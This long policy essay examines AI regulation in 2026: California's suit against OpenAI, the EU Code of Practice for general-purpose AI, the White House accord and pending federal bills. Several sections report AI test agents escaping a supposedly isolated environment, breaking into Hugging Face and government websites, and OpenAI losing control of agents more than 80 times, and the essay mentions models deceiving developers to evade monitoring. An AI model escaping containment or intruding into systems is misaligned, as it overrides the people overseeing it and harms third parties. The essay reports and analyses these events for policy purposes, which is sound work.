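California had been preparing to enforce its AI laws. In November 2025, Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* reported that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". He got a major case after AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

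Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November. He said the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the state's claims.

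The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and did not follow its own internal policies. These allegations resemble violations of SB 53, but the laws named at the head of the complaint are the state's much older ones on unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition law covers illegal business practices in general, so the state might still use a breach of SB 53 to support its case. No separate enforcement action under SB 53 seems to have become public by late 2026.

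The older laws have practical advantages for the state. SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. In the OpenAI case, Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he objects to, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) adds that the suit could force OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments. The $2,500 he also seeks per violation is far below SB 53's maximum, but such a court order would set safety measures that the company did not choose for itself, which SB 53 does not do.

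The case also exposes a gap in incident reporting. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported either from the Hugging Face attack. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI might have had to report the attack on that ground, though its lawyers could plausibly disagree. An earlier draft of the bill covered more incidents that caused no harm, but legislators narrowed the list in the final amendments.

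According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents. A regulator would want to study an escape that injures nobody before a worse one happens. Under the final wording, a company that has dozens of such escapes may not have to report any of them within 15 days.

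## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

California makes each large developer follow a framework that the developer writes itself. The European Union put the main duties in a statute, the AI Act of 2024, and had independent experts write a code of practice on how to meet them. Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but they must obey the act either way, which makes the arrangement a form of co-regulation.

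The act nearly relied on self-regulation for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and underlie products such as ChatGPT. In November 2023, late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of these models follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, partly out of concern for European companies such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The European Parliament wanted binding rules. The compromise reached that December imposed binding duties, which developers could meet by following a code, among other ways. Mistral and Aleph Alpha have since signed the resulting code.

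### From the statute to the code

Article 53 of the act covers every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. These providers must keep technical documentation, give information about their models to businesses that build on them, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

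The act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm from the most capable models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must also test it, including with simulated attacks. The provider must assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware.

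Article 55 doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) attributes this vagueness to how late general-purpose AI entered the negotiations. Formal standard-setting was too slow for the act's timetable, so legislators turned to a code of practice to fill in the details.

Both articles let a provider rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until the EU has a harmonized standard, which is a technical standard written by a European standards body at the European Commission's request. A provider that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply. Following the code gives less protection, because adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the copy of the code published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks.

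A provider that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing reduces a company's paperwork and gives it more legal certainty than those other means. A company that refuses to sign avoids the code's measures but is still bound by the duties behind them. By contrast, a mobile phone carrier that stayed out of CTIA's guidelines didn't have to send its customers any alerts.

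Article 56 of the AI Act made the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, responsible for getting a code written by 2 May 2025. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Commission could impose common rules itself if there was no adequate code by 2 August. The Act only allowed the Commission to step in, whereas the American garage door law had required an agency to impose rules.

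The Commission may also approve a code through a legal act that gives it general validity throughout the EU. On 1 August 2025, it instead issued a non-binding opinion that the code met the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*.

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million. California can seek at most $1 million per violation of its law. The Commission can impose these fines for violations of the act, but not for breaking a commitment in the code alone. When it sets a fine, it must take the company's commitments under the code into account.

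### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and they consulted more than 1,000 companies, academics, rights holders and civil society groups, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority. Nine of the experts led the work on the chapter for the most advanced models, published as *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). They included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist well known for his warnings about AI. Trade associations had produced the industry codes for chemicals, video games and phone bills, whereas people chosen by the regulator decided the wording of this one after hearing from the companies.

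Drafts of the code appeared in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. The most disputed change was to the list of risks that developers had to assess. The first draft included large-scale discrimination, but the third moved it and other risks to fundamental rights to a list that developers only had to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested, and the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the talks.

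The final text requires signatories to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also requires them to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and to treat any they find in the same way, though a developer that looks carelessly may find none.

Critics suspected that companies had too much influence over such changes. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that model developers, unlike other participants, had their own workshops with the chairs. In June, Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati made a similar case in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, published in the online magazine Tech Policy Press.

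The act partly justifies this access, since Article 56 lets the AI Office invite all providers to help draw up a code, while it gives civil society and academics a supporting role. The drafters also needed to know what developers could do in practice. But companies that expect a regulator to judge them by a code have an interest in making it easy to satisfy, and the experts could have met other groups just as often.

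Companies and the US government complained that the code was too demanding. In April 2025 the Trump administration urged the EU to abandon the draft, according to LB.ua's *Єврокомісія допускає відтермінування частини положень закону ЄС про штучний інтелект* (2025), a Ukrainian report based on Politico. The law firm Latham & Watkins warned in *EU AI Act* that the final code's detailed instructions for organizing compliance and audits could clash with a company's existing procedures. It also found the code too vague in places, such as on what counts as a serious incident.

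### What the Safety and Security chapter requires

The code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two explain how to meet Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk and contains ten commitments.

A signatory starts by writing a safety framework and giving the AI Office an unredacted copy. The framework defines tiers of risk, mostly by what a model can do, and specifies which safeguards each tier needs and what level of risk the signatory will accept. The signatory must review the framework at least once a year and record what changed, and why, with every update.

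For each model, the company then identifies the systemic risks, tests for them, estimates how likely harm is and how severe it could be, and compares the result with its own criteria. It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, or else restrict, withhold or withdraw it.

Before release, the company sends the AI Office a report that describes the model and its tests and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. The company can release the model without waiting for the office to approve the report. The company can also send the full report up to 15 working days late if it has a good reason and provides an interim version on time.

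After release, the company monitors the model and reports serious incidents. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm.

| Incident involving the model | Time to report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

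Unlike California's rule on loss of control, the five-day rule can apply even if nobody is injured, so it could cover cases like OpenAI's escaped agents.

The chapter also requires signatories to assign responsibility for risk to particular managers and not to retaliate against employees who alert the authorities. It requires less public disclosure than California does. Signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The public therefore depends on the AI Office to notice a weak framework.

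### What the code took from the companies and what it added

The companies' voluntary frameworks already included capability tiers, safeguards matched to each tier, and testing before release. The code differs most from those frameworks where a company had left itself free to change its commitments.

Anthropic had already signed the code when it dropped its pause pledge, and the code still commits it not to proceed with a model whose systemic risks it judges unacceptable. The code contains no general exception for a company whose rivals are moving faster. But Anthropic sets the criteria for acceptable risk and could loosen them under competitive pressure, although it would have to explain the change to a regulator that can demand more.

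The code also requires more protection against theft by employees. The final version required each signatory to set a security goal that covers insider threats, two months after Anthropic excluded theft by technically sophisticated employees from its own security standard. The code doesn't specify how skilled an insider a company must be able to stop, so the two texts may be compatible, but Anthropic can no longer decide entirely by itself which insiders its security must cover.

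The code's largest addition to developers' own frameworks is probably independent external evaluation. Under those frameworks, developers could usually decide when to bring in outsiders and what to let them see. The code makes external evaluation the default, with exceptions if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if the company searches for qualified evaluators and can't find any. There are few such evaluators, so the second exception could apply often.

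The AI Act does not clearly require external evaluators. Article 55 requires model evaluations, and the preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing". Yet Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Portuguese journalists in November 2026 that the act obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). If the Commission reads the act this way, it now treats a measure from the voluntary code as a legal requirement for all developers of such models. A company that hasn't signed the code could challenge that reading in court.

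### Who signed and who refused

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta had not signed, and neither had DeepSeek or any other large Chinese developer. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The requirement for outside evaluators gives some support to the complaint that the code exceeds the act. Legal uncertainty is a less convincing reason not to sign, because a company without the code has even less idea what will satisfy the regulator. Meta may have thought that signing would make it harder to argue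 later that the act requires less than the code does.

xAI objected that parts of the act and the code would damage innovation, and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Google signed, but it also warned that the rules could slow the development of AI in Europe and expose trade secrets.

Refusing to sign the code probably gains a company less than it seems. The Commission expects a provider that hasn't signed to explain how it complies, for example by comparing its own measures with those in the code, and has warned that it may ask for more information. The Commission's power to act against individual companies also reduces the free-riding that weakened the European carmakers' agreement. If Meta does less than the signatories, the Commission can order it to do more and fine it, without waiting for the whole industry to miss a target.

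### Whether the code weakened the law

The AI Act was already in force when drafting of the code began, so the code could not forestall it. The code could still weaken the act in practice by adopting a lenient interpretation of its vague duties. The best evidence that this happened is the removal of discrimination from the compulsory list of risks. The requirements for insider security, outside evaluation and incident reports are evidence against it, since they go beyond what companies had promised voluntarily.

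The code may also have protected the law from delay. Companies wanted the EU to "stop the clock" by postponing deadlines until the supporting documents were ready. In June 2025, with the code overdue, Virkkunen said the EU should not rule out postponing parts of the act if standards and guidelines weren't ready in time, as LB.ua reported. A month later, dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause. Mistral supported the appeal, then announced within days that it would sign the code.

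The rules for general-purpose models took effect on time, three weeks after the experts finished the code. The rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, depended on technical standards that were running late. The EU has since postponed these rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

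The comparison suggests that a finished code removed one good argument for delay. But the high-risk rules affect far more European businesses, while the duties for the most advanced models apply mainly to a few American companies. That difference might have led to the same outcome even if both sets of rules had been ready.

### The first months of enforcement

Providers had to comply from 2 August 2025, though models released before then have until August 2027. The Commission could not investigate or fine providers until August 2026. During the first year, the AI Office discussed compliance informally with companies. It still prefers to try such talks first, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If they fail, it can demand information, test a model itself, order the company to reduce risks, fine the company, or have the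 model restricted or withdrawn.

The powers took effect just after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during testing. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He added that the Commission could recall a model in an extreme case.

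By then, the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. One asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks. Some of these companies may have had only old models, and so still had time to publish.

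Accounts of these requests differ on their date and legal force. Mondaq dates them to 29 August and calls them legally binding, with fines for companies that ignore them or give misleading answers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and gives their title as "Simple request for information". Mätzler is probably right about the date, because he is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers before the regulator. The word "simple" raises some doubt about the legal force, because a company may decline to answer a simple request about certain AI systems. But for general-purpose models, Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request. Virkkunen said in November that all the companies asked about security had answered.

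On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which ones affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed. Virkkunen said that both had reported incidents, as the act requires, but that the Commission lacked a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also thought that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, which would limit what a reporting duty can reveal, however large the fine.

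There is also a dispute over whether the act covers these incidents at all. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers think this puts the testing out of the act's reach. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the act, also see a gap. Regnier replied that the Commission can act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

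Both sides can cite the act's text. Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use, which would mean little if development were wholly exempt, but the exemption is broad. The code could help because signatories have promised to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. However, if a court found that the act did not cover testing, the Commission could not impose a statutory penalty for breaking that part of the promise.

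The Commission must also be able to check what companies report. Earlier in 2026, it depended on companies to offer access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered access to one of its cybersecurity models, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no agreement. The EU tested Mythos only after months of delay that followed US export control orders. The Commission can now demand access, but this may not help much if the US government forbids a company to grant it.

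The AI Office has about 125 employees, which Benifei considers far too few. In an open letter summarized by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, three civil society organizations point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They ask the EU to develop its own means of verifying claims about computing power and test results. By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced a fine or an order against a developer under these rules.

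### The disinformation code

The EU took these steps in the opposite order with disinformation. Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed a voluntary code in 2018, when no EU statute dealt with the problem as a whole. Signatories expanded it in 2022, the year the EU adopted the Digital Services Act, which makes very large online platforms assess and reduce the risks they pose to society. In February 2025 the Commission recognized it as a code of conduct under that act, effective 1 July.

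Companies can still refuse to join the code, but independent auditors now check every year whether the very large platforms that joined have kept their commitments. The Commission can also use the code as a benchmark when it judges whether a platform has done enough about disinformation.

The prospect of stricter oversight made some companies promise less. Twitter had already left the disinformation code in 2023. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would withdraw from all the fact-checking commitments before the code gained its new status. Google could remain a signatory because the code lets each company choose which measures to accept. AI developers can only accept or refuse a whole chapter of the AI code, so a company that doesn't want to promise outside evaluation has to give up the legal benefits of the entire Safety and Security chapter.

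## The White House Accord of 2026 and the federal bills beside it

The United States had no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act in 2026. On 29 September, after a summer in which AI agents broke into other organizations' systems, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed a one-page voluntary safety accord. The same day, a Republican senator blocked a bill that would have created a federal AI safety board. Federal legislation was in trouble well before the signing, though the two events look connected.

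### The dispute over state laws

Congress had spent much of its effort on whether to override state AI laws, a separate question from what a federal safety law should require. In 2025 some members tried to impose a moratorium on those laws. Semafor attributes the failure of that year's attempt at federal preemption to opposition among Republicans.

That December, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to sue states with "onerous" AI laws and to limit those states' access to certain federal funds, including broadband money, according to Mollenkamp's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics*. The order is weaker than federal preemption because a state law stays in force unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it. Route Fifty's *House hearings highlight AI divides* (2026) notes that the order could face legal challenges. Illinois still passed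 its law requiring audits the following July.

If Congress preempted the state laws without replacing them with binding rules, developers would no longer have to publish and follow a safety framework, and the public could rely only on their voluntary commitments. But companies also have a fair complaint about having to follow several state laws, particularly if the states set different deadlines for reporting the same incident.

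### Voluntary testing and escaped agents

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed another order, under which developers could voluntarily let the government review powerful new models for national security risks for up to 30 days before launch. The stated policy of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, is to work "collaboratively with the private sector". PPC Land (2026) contrasts it with President Biden's AI order, which placed requirements on developers until Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

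The administration announced in early August that it had finished the framework for these reviews, but did not publish it or say when companies would start using it (Fortune, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly seen a draft and sent edits. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration for details. The office of one of them, Mark Warner of Virginia, complained in a press release of opaque standards for judging a model's risk (*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). In 1994, by contrast, anyone could read the video game bill and see what an adequate rating system had to do.

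The June order may have hindered legislation. Semafor, apparently referring to the order, described "another wrench in the works" for a deal in Congress that already seemed unlikely. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, asked for a few days "to put everything together again". However, a surprise order can disrupt negotiations without persuading anyone that voluntary testing is enough.

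In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Within weeks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to meet Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, and members of Congress were talking about a compulsory "kill switch", according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*. The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* reports September disclosures that OpenAI's agents had also accessed the websites of three federal agencies and tried to get into an Australian government site. The company cancelled the release of its latest model after it fell short in internal safety tests.

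These incidents gave lawmakers a much more concrete reason to act than they had in 2023. Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI by mid-September. Some industry leaders, including Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, also wanted more government oversight.

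But Trump opposed it. On 14 September he dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", according to The Korea Times' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Vice President JD Vance urged caution, and House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House. The incidents therefore increased support for a law but did not make it likely to pass soon.

The economists' models suggest that a threat of this kind produces only a modest code. In the earlier worked example, firms would accept a voluntary strictness of up to about 4.2 if the law had an even chance of passing, but only up to about 1.3 if it had a 5 percent chance. However, the example assumes that firms dislike the law, and at least some companies that signed the accord had asked for a law.

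### What six companies promised

The accord's full title is *White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to use it.) Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
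2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord has no penalty and no deadline. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore decide whom to hire and what to show them. The quoted text also doesn't require a company to publish the auditor's findings or send them to the government.

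Still, in the third layer the six companies promised more than California requires of them, because legislators removed compulsory audits from the state's SB 53 before it passed. The promise might become partly enforceable. If a company wrote the audits into the safety framework it publishes under that law, the state could fine it for skipping them, at least until the company changed the framework.

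Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. Many others attended the White House lunch that day but did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Isenstadt and Curi (2026) obtained an advance guest list with 31 names for *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch*.

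Microsoft and Amazon had signed the Seoul commitments and the EU code, so they don't seem to object to safety promises in general. Meta, by contrast, refused to sign the EU code, partly because it thought the code went beyond the law, but it signed the accord. Meta's choice is easier to understand given that the EU code has ten detailed commitments and a regulator that reads the results, while the accord has neither.

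### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. When reporters asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people," according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). His better argument, quoted in Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*, was that "we automatically have regulation" through the Justice Department and the FBI. Existing criminal law does apply to hacking, whether by a person or an AI agent, but it was written for people who intend to break into a system. Prosecutors may struggle to show that a company intended what its AI agents did.

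Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in the technology, in a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei signed but told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, said before the lunch that it would be a failure if nobody proposed real guardrails.

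Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, made the most specific case against relying on promises. He said the companies were heading for the biggest stock market flotations in history, and he doubted that they would restrain themselves when they could raise their share price instead. His argument applies even to a company that means to keep the accord, because its board still has to decide how long an audit should delay a profitable model, and its shareholders will want a short delay.

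One sentence of the accord concerns legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." It doesn't say what would lead to codification. In 1999, the European Commission told carmakers that it intended to propose a law if they failed to meet a specific target by a set year. The six companies have no such target, so a later president or Congress could not cite a missed one as a reason to legislate.

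### Binding proposals in the Senate

On 29 September, before the White House released the accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. This procedure skips committees and debate but fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected.

Warner's new bill, which did not yet have a number, would have created an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have had to implement safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, 50 percent longer than the voluntary review under the June order. Warner said he had pared the bill down as far as possible. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat who supported it, saw it as one part of a wider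 approach to controlling AI.

Cruz told the Senate that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also said that federal standards had to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", described AI as a race with China, and warned against legislating hastily. Some of these objections had merit. A board that can hold up a model is powerful, and a bill without a committee hearing has had little scrutiny, though Cruz chaired the committee that could have held one.

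Cruz was also negotiating a bill on catastrophic risks with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, but the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the committee would not act before the November elections and quoted Cruz as saying he was frustrated by the lack of agreement.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced their own bill a year earlier. It would make developers submit information to the Department of Energy before deploying an advanced system, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Hawley's office. In mid-September they pressed congressional leaders for a vote on it, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol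 Hill*.

The day after the accord, Hawley described another bill, which would make companies liable for damage done by agents they designed recklessly. It would also let prosecutors charge a company that knew its agents could commit crimes and failed to create reasonable safeguards. He said companies would focus more on training if they had to pay for the results. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he also rejected an antitrust exemption for AI companies and any role for them in writing the rules. The 1994 video game bill had such an exemption, but Hawley thinks coordination mainly benefits the companies. The accord leaves the antitrust question unresolved, since its signatories have agreed to set standards together without an exemption from antitrust law.

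On 7 October Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, published an outline for a stricter law. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* summarizes the outline, and the table compares it with the accord and Warner's bill.

| | White House accord | Warner's bill | Cantwell's outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standards | The companies, at regular meetings | A new board in the Commerce Department | The National Institute of Standards and Technology |
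| Checks by outsiders | An auditor or evaluator that each company works with | The board gets access at least 45 days before release | Testing by government and independent experts, and audits before release |
| Reporting of incidents | To the company's own board | Within 30 days, or 72 hours if there is an imminent threat to national security | Required for loss of control over agents and other serious failures |
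| Legal force | None | Binding if passed | Binding if Congress turns it into a law |

The accord, Warner's proposal and Cantwell's proposal all include some check by people outside the team that built the model. Under Warner's and Cantwell's proposals, though, someone outside the company would learn what the check found.

### Whether the accord stopped a bill

Cruz objected before the White House released the accord, and the reasons he gave did not include the companies' promises. Before 5 a.m. that day, Everett and Gold reported that his talks with Klobuchar were deadlocked. Trump had rejected new limits on AI two weeks earlier.

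An earlier bill from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would have required a kill switch in every advanced model sold in the United States. Companies, not the government, would have decided when to use it. Kennedy asked for unanimous consent on 16 September, and Rand Paul of Kentucky, who had also blocked quick renewal of the chemical security programme in 2023, objected. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul worried that the requirement could reach search engines and medical software, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks. Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay. His bill failed in the same way as Warner's, but before the accord existed.

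The comparison is limited because one objection defeats a request for unanimous consent, so neither episode shows how a majority of senators would have voted. Both senators presumably knew that someone might object, and may have wanted opponents to object publicly before the elections.

Congress also had little time left to legislate. Duball (2026) counted only 33 days after 21 July on which both chambers were due to sit that year, and described disputes that lawmakers had not resolved. Senators left for the election recess soon after the accord, and Warner expected them to stay away until after 3 November (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

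The accord could have had some effect before anyone signed it. People in Washington knew the lunch was coming, and a senator who expected a White House announcement might have preferred to wait. But Roll Call's account of Cruz's speech does not report him citing the coming accord as a reason to hold back.

The best evidence that the accord mattered comes from Speaker Johnson, who largely controls which bills reach the House floor. After the lunch, he did not commit to any legislation and instead praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its layers of internal and external review. If the accord were forestalling legislation, we would expect someone with power over a law's fate to point to the code when asked about the law, as Johnson did. Yet he had said the day before that the country did not need to "hyper-regulate" AI because doing so would mean losing the race to China. The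 accord gave him a better answer for reporters, but he probably would have avoided committing to legislation without it.

In most of the earlier cases, firms offered a code to officials who were threatening a law. Here the president was most opposed to a law, while several of the companies had asked for more oversight. Basu describes Trump as having extracted the accord from them. The accord protected the administration at least as much as the industry, since Trump could say he had dealt with the incidents without breaking his promise never to "stifle" AI. A company that wanted binding rules for its competitors got much less than it had asked for.

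Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, suggested that legislators could instead learn from such promises. He proposed finding out what "self-imposed" rules the companies thought they could work within, perhaps leading to some form of certification. If Congress later requires outside audits, the accord will make it hard for the six signatories to argue that audits are impossible, though they could still argue that they are already doing them.

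### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. From January they will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). More than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, but the question combined two subjects. Someone who voted against a data centre because of rising electricity bills may have no opinion on whether a developer should hire an auditor.

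Lawmakers were still drafting ambitious bills after the accord. In the House, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was reworking the FRONTIER Act, which she had written with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. In June, Representative Obernolte's office (2026) had published a much broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. It began with rules for frontier AI and defined acceptable protection against catastrophe partly in terms of a model's expected benefits.

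Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, describe three changes in Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act. It would expand the reporting of safety incidents and override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also require developers to disclose any recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to create new models with little human work) and have it audited.

The third change would make the federal law a minimum, much like the garage door statute of 1990. California and New York could then keep any duty that went beyond it, and Illinois could keep its audits if they were stricter than what Congress required. Supporters of state laws would lose little, but companies that want a single national rule would not get one, so they would have less reason to support the bill.

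Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him. Democrats can pass a bill in the new House on their own. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to vote with them. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, which means 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans even if every Democrat voted to override. A stricter bill may therefore be less likely to become law than the one Trahan and Obernolte wrote together.

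Some Republicans were still interested. More than two dozen House members had joined the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. The caucus plans to help write bills and to quickly investigate AI malfunctions so that Congress can respond. Cruz said in November that he hoped the two parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

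Democrats had not settled how to proceed either. John Hickenlooper of Colorado, who wants strong requirements for outside evaluation, proposed a special Senate committee on AI. He admitted there was "a perception that we haven't done anything". Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on 1 December, promised comprehensive legislation but had not taken a position on the proposed committee. In the House, some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against a similar panel because it would take work from their committees.

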